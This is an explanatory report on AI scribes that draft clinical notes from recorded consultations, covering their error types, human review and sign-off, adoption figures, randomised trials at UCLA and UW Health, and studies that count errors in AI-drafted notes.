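# Human review of AI assistants in clinical documentation and other routine professional work

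## What do these assistants do, and what is the reviewer asked to check?

An AI documentation assistant is a program that produces text a professional would otherwise write or correct by hand. The best-studied kind is the AI scribe, which records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. Many researchers call it an ambient scribe, and the British health service calls it ambient voice technology. Other assistants summarize recordings of meetings or interviews, or correct spelling, grammar and style. Most current products rely on a large language model, a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. They usually come with the condition that a person reads and approves the result before it becomes final.

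In medicine, the appeal of these assistants is that they could save time. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, cite a study of family doctors who spent nearly six hours a day in the electronic health record, a quarter of that time on documentation. Older dictation software saved typing, but doctors still had to compose the note and dictate it. An AI scribe works from the conversation between doctor and patient. Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025), in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, place AI scribes in a three-stage scheme that Coiera and colleagues proposed in 2018. In the human-led stage, the clinician writes and the software supplies templates or dictation. In the "mixed-initiative" stage, the software turns the conversation into a summary and the clinician finishes it. In the computer-led stage, the software would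 do the whole job and involve a person only for exceptions. Leung and her co-authors judge that health care has moved firmly into the mixed stage within about three years.

### From the consultation to the record

*Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe on pediatric provider documentation* (Pelletier, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes how 84 clinicians at Akron Children's Hospital in Ohio tried Abridge, a commercial scribe. The family consents aloud, and the clinician records the visit on a smartphone, which sends the encrypted audio to a remote server. Speech-recognition software there produces a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a progress note. The clinician opens the draft on a web page, reads and edits it, transfers it into the patient's record and signs it. The transcript is also available, but reading it is optional. Other products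 are set up differently. DAX Copilot, the scribe in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, runs inside the record system, and its draft usually appears less than a minute after the recording stops.

Kuhn (2026) stresses in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* that each step has only the output of the previous step to work from. The language model has no access to the consulting room. An error can therefore enter at any step, and the kind of error depends a good deal on where it enters.

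An audio recording misses anything that isn't said aloud, such as the knee a patient points to while saying "here", or a swollen gland that a doctor feels but doesn't mention. Side conversations, background noise and people talking over each other also cause information to be lost. To adapt, the 17 family physicians in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* had begun phrasing some remarks for both the patient and the software.

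Speech recognition software then chooses the most likely of the word sequences that the sound could represent. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) sorts the mistakes into deletions, substitutions and additions. Drug names are often transcribed wrongly. According to *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, software in a Dutch cardiology clinic turned pantoprazole, a stomach-acid drug, into "plantenzorg", which means plant care, and turned the heart drug nebivolol into a report that the patient was having no fun. Those errors look absurd on the page, but *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review written for dentists, mentions a less obvious one, in which an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day came out as at least ten minutes. The review also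 notes that software often omits "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's entire answer, and that recognition works less well for Black patients than for white ones, and for people speaking a second language.

The same stage usually labels the speakers, a process known as diarisation. A diarisation error assigns correctly transcribed words to the wrong speaker, so a doctor's question about chest pain can turn into a patient's complaint of it.

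The language model receives the transcript and instructions about format. A common format is SOAP, which stands for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician finds), assessment and plan. A note is meant to be selective, so the model has to leave out most of the conversation, and it can also leave out things that belong in the note. Anderson and colleagues played 14 simulated consultations to five scribes. The consultations lasted 13.4 minutes on average, or about 2,000 words at an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, and the notes averaged 444 words.

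Measurements by Anderson and colleagues suggest that the quality of the note depends only partly on the quality of the transcript, although *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) treats the transcript as effectively decisive. Only 19.5% of the transcript errors reached the note, perhaps because the model's training lets it repair some misheard words. One product made 6.3 transcript errors per consultation and another made 20.9, yet their notes got nearly the same share of key clinical facts wrong. Misheard drug names did often reach the note. Many other errors arise when the assistant rewrites the transcript as a note, and Fox, Markham and colleagues isolate some of them in *One note in three* (2026). They ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and gave one of the three a finished transcript instead of audio, so speech recognition cannot explain its faults.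 Its notes still omitted diagnoses that the doctor had stated. When a clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace, its note recorded the thumb splint as applied.

People carry out the last steps and can add their own errors. O'Kane and colleagues list pasting text into the wrong patient's record as one such error, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* gives this risk as one reason to connect the scribe directly to the record system. The clinician then signs off the draft, which makes it the official record under their name.

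### One invented consultation, four drafts

Suppose, as an invented example, that a doctor sees a woman of 58 whose blood pressure has stayed high. "I'll start you on amlodipine, ten milligrams once a day," the doctor says, and then: "No, sorry, five. Five milligrams." The patient mentions that her sister's ankles swelled on the same tablets. The doctor tells her to ring the surgery if hers do, and to come back in four weeks. The scribe might produce any of these:

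| Draft | Text |
|---|---|
| Faithful | Start amlodipine 5 mg once daily. Sister had ankle swelling on amlodipine. Patient to ring if her own ankles swell. Review in four weeks. |
| Faulty A | Start amlodipine 10 mg once daily. Sister had ankle swelling on amlodipine. Patient to ring if her own ankles swell. Review in four weeks. |
| Faulty B | Start amlodipine 5 mg once daily. Review in four weeks. |
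| Faulty C | Start amlodipine 5 mg once daily. Previous ankle swelling on amlodipine. Patient to ring if it recurs. Review in four weeks. |

Draft A keeps a dose that the doctor withdrew. This error is hard to check because the doctor did say "ten milligrams", and anyone who searches the transcript for those words will find them. The correction appears only in the next sentence. Kuhn lists keeping a superseded statement among the predictable faults of these systems, and advises clinicians to say aloud that the earlier figure was wrong and then state the final one in full. Fox and colleagues describe a similar error involving a retracted splint, which they could not place in any published classification of scribe errors. They saw it in a single consultation, and it concerned a device rather than a dose, so the case shows that the error happens but gives little evidence of how often.

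Draft B contains an *omission*. Every sentence in it is true, but it leaves out the doctor's warning about swollen ankles, which belongs in the note. A note is not a transcript, and clinicians leave things out too. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) cites work in home nursing in which about half the problems that patients and nurses discussed never reached the record. Deciding whether a missing detail is an error or good editing takes clinical judgement.

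Draft C contains a *misattribution*, a real statement assigned to the wrong person, time or condition. It attributes the sister's side effect to the patient, and a later doctor may avoid a useful drug because of it. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described a similar error in a real draft, which attributed a spouse's transplant status to the patient.

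A *hallucination* is content that nothing in the source supports. Here, a blood pressure of 152/94 in the note would be a hallucination if nobody had read out a figure. Fox and colleagues found a worse error in two of the three products they studied, which recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, as when the doctor glances at draft A, finds it tidy and complete, and signs. O'Kane and colleagues expect the risk to grow as the prose improves, because a fluent note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough one. An *escaped error* is an error still present after sign-off, such as the 10 mg that the next prescriber reads in the record and has no reason to doubt.

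### What the reviewer can hold the draft against

A reviewer can check whether the source supports each sentence of the draft, which exposes hallucinations, wrong numbers and misattributions. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the source and check whether everything that matters is in the draft. This requires a source more complete than the draft, and whether the reviewer has one depends on the task.

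| Task | What the reviewer can check against | What is hardest to find |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical note-taking | The clinician's own memory, sometimes a transcript or a recording | Missing details that the clinician has also forgotten |
| Meeting summarising | The memories of several people, sometimes a transcript or a recording | What the group agreed, and who took it on |
| Proofreading | The complete original text | Small edits that alter the meaning, and mistakes that the software left alone |

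A clinician has the advantage of having been at the consultation and knowing what she concluded from it, but she may be reading the draft after seeing a dozen other patients. To correct an omission, she must both notice that something is missing and recall what it was, as Anderson and colleagues point out. She could check the note against a recording, but playing it back takes as long as the consultation did. A transcript is quicker to read, but it is also produced by software. If the software misheard a drug name, the transcript and the note may agree and both be wrong. Some products, including Amazon's HealthScribe, link passages of the note to the transcript, as Topaz and colleagues mention. These links help her check the sentences that are in the note, but information the note omits has no link.

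Checking a meeting summary can depend on what several people remember. If a summary says Priya will finish the budget by Friday, but she remembers promising only to find out whether Friday was possible, the chair who approves the summary may not know which is right. A recording can establish what was said, but not always whether it amounted to a promise. Relying on several people's memories can be better than relying on one person's, provided that everyone concerned reads the summary soon after the meeting.

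When an assistant proofreads a text, the original is kept word for word. A comparison program can mark every insertion and deletion, so the reviewer can spot a lost sentence without relying on memory. The reviewer can also look at every change, which a reviewer of a clinical note cannot do. Judging whether a change alters the meaning is still up to the reviewer. For example, changing "the patients who recovered went home" to "the patients, who recovered, went home" implies that all the patients recovered. Mistakes that the software failed to correct are not marked, so finding them means reading the entire text. If the software rewrites heavily, the marked changes become so dense that the comparison is little use, and the task becomes more like checking a summary.

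By this measure, proofreading is the easiest of the three to review and a meeting summary is generally the hardest. But a clinical note without a recording, read at the end of a long day, may well be harder to check than the summary of a short meeting that everyone has just left.

### Approval beforehand, monitoring afterwards

*Human in the loop* means nothing the assistant produces takes effect until a person approves it. *After-the-fact monitoring* means the output takes effect first, and someone later examines a sample or looks into complaints. NHS England asks for both. Users must review and approve outputs before any further action, and organisations must also audit the documentation and go through incident reports. Akron also had both, with clinicians signing every note and records and billing specialists periodically auditing some of them.

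Approval can stop the 10 mg dose before a pharmacist dispenses it, while monitoring may find it only after the patient has taken the tablets. But an auditor who looks across hundreds of notes can see that a product regularly drops diagnoses, which a clinician reading one draft at a time could easily miss. The computer-led stage in Coiera's scheme would involve a human only in the exceptions and rely on monitoring for the rest.

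This definition of human in the loop requires a person to approve the draft but not to compare it with anything, so a click without reading would meet it. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* goes further, telling users to check the notes every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and to correct inaccuracies before the text enters the record. It also allows the organisation to delete the recording and transcript after sign-off, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Deletion protects the patient's privacy but removes the best evidence that a note is wrong, so an auditor who later opens draft A will see only an ordinary dose of a common drug.

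## Where are AI scribes used in clinics, and what have the trials found?

Many American outpatient clinics and some emergency departments now routinely use AI scribes, and hospital wards are beginning to adopt them. Estimates of their use vary because some count hospitals that have bought a scribe, some count clinicians who use one, and some count visits in which clinicians switch one on.

### How widely clinicians use them

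The broadest adoption figures come from a study of more than 6,500 US hospitals, reported in TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. Of these hospitals, 42.4% keep their records on Epic, the market leader. By June 2025, 62.6% of the Epic hospitals had adopted an ambient AI tool. They make up about a quarter of all the hospitals in the study, not counting any adopters that use other record systems. Among the Epic hospitals, 70.2% of nonprofits had adopted a tool, compared with 28.8% of for-profits, and adoption was higher at hospitals with higher operating margins.

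Access for individual clinicians is patchier. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* cites experts who estimated at the start of 2026 that a third of providers had access to a scribe. The American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report*, based on a 2026 survey of 1,692 physicians, found that over 80% used some kind of AI professionally. Far fewer used it for paperwork. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* reports that 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, a category that could include software other than scribes.

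Some health systems report much higher use. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned*, Stanford Health Care reports 48% adoption, while its executives had expected 30% by then, and Boston Children's Hospital says a little more than half of its outpatient clinicians use a scribe. Neither says how often a clinician must use the tool to count as a user. Afshar and Baumann (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that 556 clinicians at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, have a scribe, and that it drafts 64.2% of the notes for which it could be used. UW Health also had a financial reason to expand, because the number of clinicians with a remote human note-taker fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million.

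Health systems usually introduce AI scribes in outpatient clinics first, both primary care and specialist. WashU (2026) describes such a rollout in St Louis, which followed a pilot with nearly 500 physicians. Emergency departments are adopting scribes too. More than 150 emergency clinicians at Boston Children's use one each month, and the hospital's chief medical information officer says it is now rare for an emergency doctor there not to. PYMNTS's *Doctors Stop Typing as AI Takes Over the Chart* draws on a vendor's announcement to report a Brooklyn pilot with 50 physicians in family medicine, internal medicine, cardiology and the emergency department. When Stanford gave its figures, it had finished its outpatient rollout and was still preparing to launch on the wards.

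### Two scribes against usual care at UCLA

Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to DAX Copilot, a competing scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. They ran the trial for two months from November 2024 and published it as *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). The main outcome was the time a physician spent on each note. The table shows each scribe's results relative to usual care. Brackets show the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data.

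| Outcome | Nabla | DAX Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time per note | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) |
| Mini-Z, a survey of burnout and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) |
| Task load (0 to 400, lower is better) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) |

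The time saved looks small in minutes. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds in the Nabla group, and from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds in the usual-care group, which had no scribe. Because the usual-care group also got 18 seconds faster, only about 23 seconds of the Nabla group's 41-second drop can be attributed to the scribe, or less than eight minutes over 20 notes. DAX users' times also fell, but not by enough to distinguish the effect from zero.

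Light use probably reduced the average time savings. Physicians used DAX in 33.5% of their visits and Nabla in 29.5%, but the trial compared whole groups of physicians, so the averages include visits without a scribe. A physician who used a scribe for every patient might save much more time. It is less clear that Nabla is faster than DAX. *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, the preprint of the same trial, compares the two directly and puts Nabla 7.8% ahead, with an interval that barely excludes no difference.

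Burnout improved by about 7% relative to usual care in both groups, although only the Nabla group clearly saved time. A scribe may help physicians in ways other than saving time, for instance by sparing them the effort of remembering a conversation while they type. But the physicians were volunteers who knew whether they had been given the new tool, and they rated their own exhaustion, so some of the improvement could be enthusiasm. Task load clearly fell among DAX users and in the preprint's figure for both groups combined, but the result for Nabla alone is less certain because its interval just includes zero. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a later systematic review, nevertheless calls the fall significant for both scribes.

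### A staggered trial in Wisconsin

The second trial, at UW Health, used Abridge. Majid Afshar, Mary Ryan Baumann and their colleagues enrolled 66 clinicians, of whom 48 were physicians and the rest nurse practitioners or physician assistants. All of them eventually got the scribe, but at randomly assigned times. One group began in week 1, another in week 7 and the last in week 13 of the 24-week trial, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). This *stepped-wedge* design lets researchers compare clinicians who have the tool with those still waiting for it, and with their own results from before they had it. UW Health bought its licences from Abridge, which did not fund the study.

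The trial had two main outcomes. The first, a burnout score that combines work exhaustion with feeling detached from other people, fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. The second outcome, professional fulfilment, rose by 0.14 points (p = 0.04). This rise was not statistically significant because the team had split the usual 0.05 threshold evenly between the two outcomes, which set the limit for each at 0.025.

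Clinicians also spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less per day on notes. This result barely changed when Afshar and Baumann removed the most extreme 0.5% of observations. Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day, but without the top 3% of observations the reduction was only about 11 minutes and no longer statistically significant. The researchers attribute the extreme values to how they converted the record system's usage data to a standard eight-hour day.

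### Larger studies with weaker comparisons

In the largest study, which was not randomised, Lisa Rotenstein, Rebecca Mishuris and colleagues at Mass General Brigham and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions for more than two years. HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026) reports that 21% of them adopted a scribe, and that adoption was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. RheumNow's *Modest Benefits with AI Scribes on EHR Documentation* (2026) gives these as daily savings of 10% and 3%. Adopters saw about one more patient every two weeks, which brought in $167 a month per clinician. Their time in the record system outside working hours did not change significantly.

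Clinicians who used the scribe in more than half their visits cut their documentation time by three times as much, but only 32% of adopters used it that often. The others may have had good reasons to use it less, such as visits where a scribe works poorly, and heavy users may be those whose work suits it best, so the result doesn't show that the others should use it more. Mishuris doubts that such modest savings can fully explain the drop in burnout that earlier studies reported.

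One of those earlier studies, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, surveyed 263 clinicians in six health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe. The share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from that of other changes over the same period. At UCLA, such a comparison would have nearly doubled Nabla's apparent effect on time.

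*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result on burnout from a similar comparison. The study followed 79 clinicians at Hawaii Pacific Health through a three-month pilot of Abridge. The share reporting burnout fell from 59.5% to 50.6%, a change that could easily be chance in a group that size. Among the 45 clinicians who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes, time spent on notes per appointment fell from 7.14 to 5.63 minutes, saving 13.6 minutes a day.

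These notes also became 7% longer. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises another study with the same pattern. Longer notes give the reviewer more to read, so part of the time saved in writing may be taken from the time available for checking.

The Wisconsin, five-institution and Hawaii studies differ in design, yet all found savings of roughly 14 to 22 minutes a day. A modest saving is therefore fairly believable for willing users, but much less certain for clinicians in general. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden* counts 13 scribe studies that measured workload or burnout, with the UCLA and Wisconsin trials as the best evidence. Most of the research concerns Abridge or DAX Copilot. The paper rates the certainty of the time savings as low and calculates that the effect on burnout in a new setting could plausibly be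 nil.

### How errors come to light in these studies

The record system logs how long a clinician spends on a note, and a questionnaire can measure exhaustion reasonably well, but neither shows whether a signed note is correct. The UCLA researchers asked physicians to rate, on a five-point scale, how often they found clinically significant inaccuracies in the drafts. The ratings averaged 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, close to "occasionally". The physicians mostly mentioned omissions and wrong pronouns. The trial also recorded one adverse event, which was mild.

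Physicians can only report errors they notice. The UCLA physicians used a scribe in about 15,000 visits. If they had missed an error in one signed note in a hundred, about 150 notes would have had such errors without affecting the survey answers. Careless checking would make a scribe look better, because a physician who skims the drafts finds fewer faults to report. The single adverse event is also weak reassurance, because someone has to notice a harm and connect it with the note. A wrong dose or a false allergy may sit in the record for years before another clinician acts on it.

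In Hawaii, clinicians audited their own notes, and the analysis included 494 of these audits. The clinicians gave 86.6% of the notes one of the top two ratings for accuracy and 82.5% one of the top two for thoroughness (no critical omissions). Twenty-three notes got one of the bottom two ratings for accuracy. The clinicians left 21.1% of the notes unedited, and the audit cannot distinguish the drafts that were right from any that contained an error the clinician overlooked. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that self-auditing is prone to bias.

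The pilot's data on working hours give a reason for caution about self-reports. Before the pilot, 25 of the 79 clinicians said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards only six did. Among the heavy users, the record system logged a fall of less than four minutes a day, which was not statistically significant. The two figures cover different groups of clinicians, so they needn't match exactly, but the gap is wide. People who misjudge their hours by that much could also misjudge how many errors they miss.

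The Wisconsin team checked the AI-drafted notes in a way that did not rely on clinicians to notice problems. *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, Cheng's (2026) summary of the trial, reports that the researchers compared 7,966 randomly chosen notes with the transcripts of the visits. On five-point scales, the notes averaged 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. The ratings probably came from an *LLM judge*, a second language model that scores a draft against its source, since the team's published tools include one.

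These averages are good, but they can hide a minority of bad notes. The accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 0.93, which is too large for every note to have scored 4 or 5, so some must have scored 3 or less. The average doesn't show how many did, or whether their faults mattered to a patient. The comparison also assumes the transcript is correct, so it would not catch misheard drug names.

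The team also checked for *software drift*, a change in how the scribe behaves over time. A vendor can update its product without notice, so the scribe clinicians use in week 15 may differ from the one they used in week 2. Afshar and Baumann tracked daily measures of documentation and use over rolling two-week periods and tested for shifts, and any warning led to an investigation. They found no drift. This monitoring is useful, and most of the other studies report nothing like it, but it is better at detecting changes in working time than changes in content. If an update made the scribe occasionally omit a diagnosis, clinicians might keep signing notes at the same speed.

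### Settings and languages with little or no trial evidence

Both main trials took place in outpatient clinics, where a clinician usually sees one patient at a time in a quiet room. Emergency departments have adopted AI scribes on much less evidence. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier emergency studies as short, with few users. Its own study covers a 13-month rollout, but it looks back at physicians who had or hadn't used the tool rather than assigning them at random. Human scribes also set a high standard in emergency care, where a human scribe programme in two academic departments cut documentation time by 36%, according to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*.

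Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) lists a study on hospital wards at several sites, published in September 2026. It is another before-and-after comparison.

There is almost no evidence on AI scribes in intensive care. Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, knew of no earlier study in that setting. On a ward round, doctors, nurses and pharmacists talk in an open area, interrupt one another, and may be within earshot of another team's round. Verma and colleagues tested a language model and its successor on five simulated rounds. The first model's notes got 69% of the clinical details right and the successor's got 80%, with omissions the most common error. Because people had reviewed the transcripts beforehand, the experiment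 provides little evidence on whether speech recognition can handle the noise, which may be the harder problem.

Evidence on languages other than English is similarly thin. In the Wisconsin trial, English was the preferred language in 98.1% of visits, so the results are almost entirely about English-speaking patients. The clinicians in Hawaii noticed that the scribe had trouble following conversations in other languages and translating details, and they had to edit its drafts from those visits extensively. They also suspected that errors were more common in these visits, but the study did not count errors.

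## What errors do AI-drafted clinical notes contain, and how often?

Two studies published in 2026 each found errors in about a third of AI-drafted notes. Physicians judged drafts from their own visits in one study, while language models compared drafts with transcripts in the other. The similar results are partly a coincidence, because the two teams looked for different faults and applied different standards. The physicians also rated the potential harm of each error, and judged that about one draft in twenty contained an error that could seriously harm someone if nobody corrected it.

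### The kinds of error

Some omissions are harmless, but others remove what the next clinician most needs to know. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft that left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues ran through three commercial scribes, the patient answered the doctor's question about allergies, but the note recorded a new prescription and no allergy status. Fox and colleagues also cite an experiment with simulated medication histories in which adding video to the audio removed almost all the omissions.

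Hallucinations often fill a gap in the recording. In a consultation about chest pain, one scribe's note recorded an aspirin allergy when the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. Aspirin is a standard emergency treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a later clinician might withhold it needlessly. In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Other hallucinations have no obvious trigger. AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* reports errors that the Australian medical insurer Avant collected from doctors, including a record of a neurological examination that never took place.

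Among the misattributions at Taylor's hospital, one draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own, and another confused a drug the patient had stopped years ago with one stopped the day before. In Fox's material, a scribe moved a cancer from the patient's grandmother to her mother, which could change an estimate of inherited risk. When a doctor asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, the note recorded that advice as part of the current visit. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, written by Dutch cardiologists, describes a draft that included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had only described a history of cancer.

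Other errors keep the topic but change what happened. The examples in this table all come from Fox and colleagues.

| Kind of error | In the consultation | In the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | The patient takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps | Nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Wrong dose | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day |
| Reversed finding | The patient reports inflamed knees, and the doctor finds swelling and redness | The patient denies swelling and redness |
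| Plan recorded as done | The patient still has to book a heart tracing (ECG) | ECG performed in clinic today |
| Option recorded as a decision | The doctor offers a choice of two antibiotics | Two prescriptions issued |
| History recorded as examination | The doctor says on the telephone that an examination is impossible | A physical examination section that describes the rash |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | The doctor withdraws a thumb splint and chooses a wrist brace | Thumb splint applied |

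One missing or misheard word can reverse a finding. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, points out in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that "do" and "don't" sound much alike. Lost uncertainty, such as a possible diagnosis recorded as a definite one, is harder to notice because the draft still names the right condition, drug or test and only its status has changed. Scribes can also draw conclusions that the patient's words don't support. When one of Andrews's patients said she supposed she could eat more meat for protein, the scribe heard her correctly but recorded her as a vegetarian.

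Recording an examination that never happened is a particularly misleading error, because later clinicians treat examination findings as something a colleague saw or felt. A patient's description of a rash over the telephone is weaker evidence than a doctor's inspection of it, but readers can't tell the two apart if the draft records the description as an examination finding.

### What physicians at UC Davis found in their own drafts

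Taylor and colleagues ran their pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians volunteered, most of them in family practice or internal medicine, and the scribe drafted 7,545 notes for them. The team asked each physician to assess 20 drafts on a short online form. Most assessed fewer, for a total of 356.

The form covered omissions, hallucinations, accidental inclusions and bias. An accidental inclusion was real information from the visit that the scribe had misattributed or put in by mistake. Bias was wording or missing information that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients. The physician rated the risk of leaving each error uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent harm).

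| Kind of error | Drafts with this error | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

Some drafts had several kinds of error. Overall, 114 of the 356 drafts (32%) had at least one error, and 19 (5.3%) had at least one that scored 4 or 5. At that rate, a physician who sees 20 patients a day would get about one such draft every day. Hallucinations were less common than omissions but more often serious, although the numbers are too small to be sure of that.

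In the top two bands, one draft wrongly told a patient to stay on the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and another added an instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain. Most errors were much milder. One draft included the irrelevant detail that the patient could use a computer, and the physician scored it 1.

These rates could be too low because the physicians checked the drafts against their own memories, typically about four hours after the visit, not against a transcript. The published counts also seem to group errors that scored 0 with drafts that had no errors. On the other hand, the form defined an omission as anything the physician would have included in their own note, so some of the 64 may reflect personal style. Another physician might also have given the same error a different severity score.

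The drafts are also more than two years old. Vendors have since replaced the underlying models, so the rates may not hold for the versions now on sale.

### An automated census of three products

Fox and colleagues, who published their census in August 2026, work at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI systems. They therefore have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need independent checking. They used none of the company's products to count the errors, and they published their prompts and every error they counted. They withheld the notes because of the vendors' terms of service, and they don't name the three scribes.

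In 57 of the 142 consultations, British clinicians saw actors playing patients, and another 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The team wrote the remaining 40 and deliberately put details that scribes tend to get wrong into 30 of them. One scribe wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total number of notes to 565.

Language models then searched for errors and tried to eliminate false alarms:

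1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. This produced 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated how important each candidate was, and the team kept the 5,898 that it rated medium or high.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each received the full note and transcript, with an instruction to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to do so. Where they disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided.

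This left 618 verified errors in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% of notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The searches overlapped, so many of the 618 are duplicates, and the team estimates that there are about 265 distinct errors. Duplicates don't affect the share of notes, because a note counts once however many errors it contains.

These were the five largest groups:

| Group | Distinct errors (approximate) | Consultations | Scribes |
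|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication lists | 47 | 33 | All three |
| Invented name or sex | 49 | 34 | All three |
| Missing diagnosis that the doctor had stated | 32 | 22 | One |
| Invented calendar dates | 20 | 17 | Two |
| History recorded as examination | 13 | 10 | Two |

The scribes had no access to a patient record, which makes the test harder than some real deployments. A scribe inside a hospital's record system would usually have the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. That adjustment assumes a record would have prevented every error in those two groups and none in any other. A record might also prevent some medication errors, as the Dutch cardiologists suggest. In their clinic, the software can match a spoken "diuretic" to the exact drug and dose in the patient's chart.

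The share of notes with an error was 21.3% for one scribe, 40.4% for another and 42.3% for the third. These rates don't rank the scribes fairly, because the first received written transcripts and the other two worked from audio. The rate also varied with the source of the consultations. It was 43.4% for the British recordings, 28.3% for the American ones and 18.3% for the scenarios with deliberate traps, so the traps didn't inflate the overall rate. A different mix of consultations would have produced a different overall rate.

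Two clinicians checked small samples of the possible errors without knowing which candidates the models had upheld. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 upheld candidates, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 that she saw. But the clinicians also judged all 13 rejected candidates that the team had mixed in to be real errors. Either the models had thrown out many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error. The samples are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

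The verified errors also look more serious than those at UC Davis. Under the census's written rubric, 77% were critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety, whereas physicians at UC Davis rated 84% of the errors there as mild to moderate. Much of this difference probably comes from the selection process, which removed most minor errors before grading.

### Why published rates differ so much

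In Anderson and colleagues' simulated consultations, five AI scribes made an average of 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm, according to Federal Practitioner. At UC Davis, only one draft in twenty had an error that the physician considered potentially serious. The errors were counted differently, and the scribes may also have differed somewhat in quality.

One difference is the unit. Asgari and colleagues published one of the lowest figures in 2025, in work with links to a vendor. As Fox and colleagues summarise it, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. They also found that the notes had omitted information from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. These percentages sound tiny beside 31.3%, but a note contains many sentences. If each sentence in a 30-sentence note has a 1.47% chance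 of containing a hallucination, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one in the note is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%.

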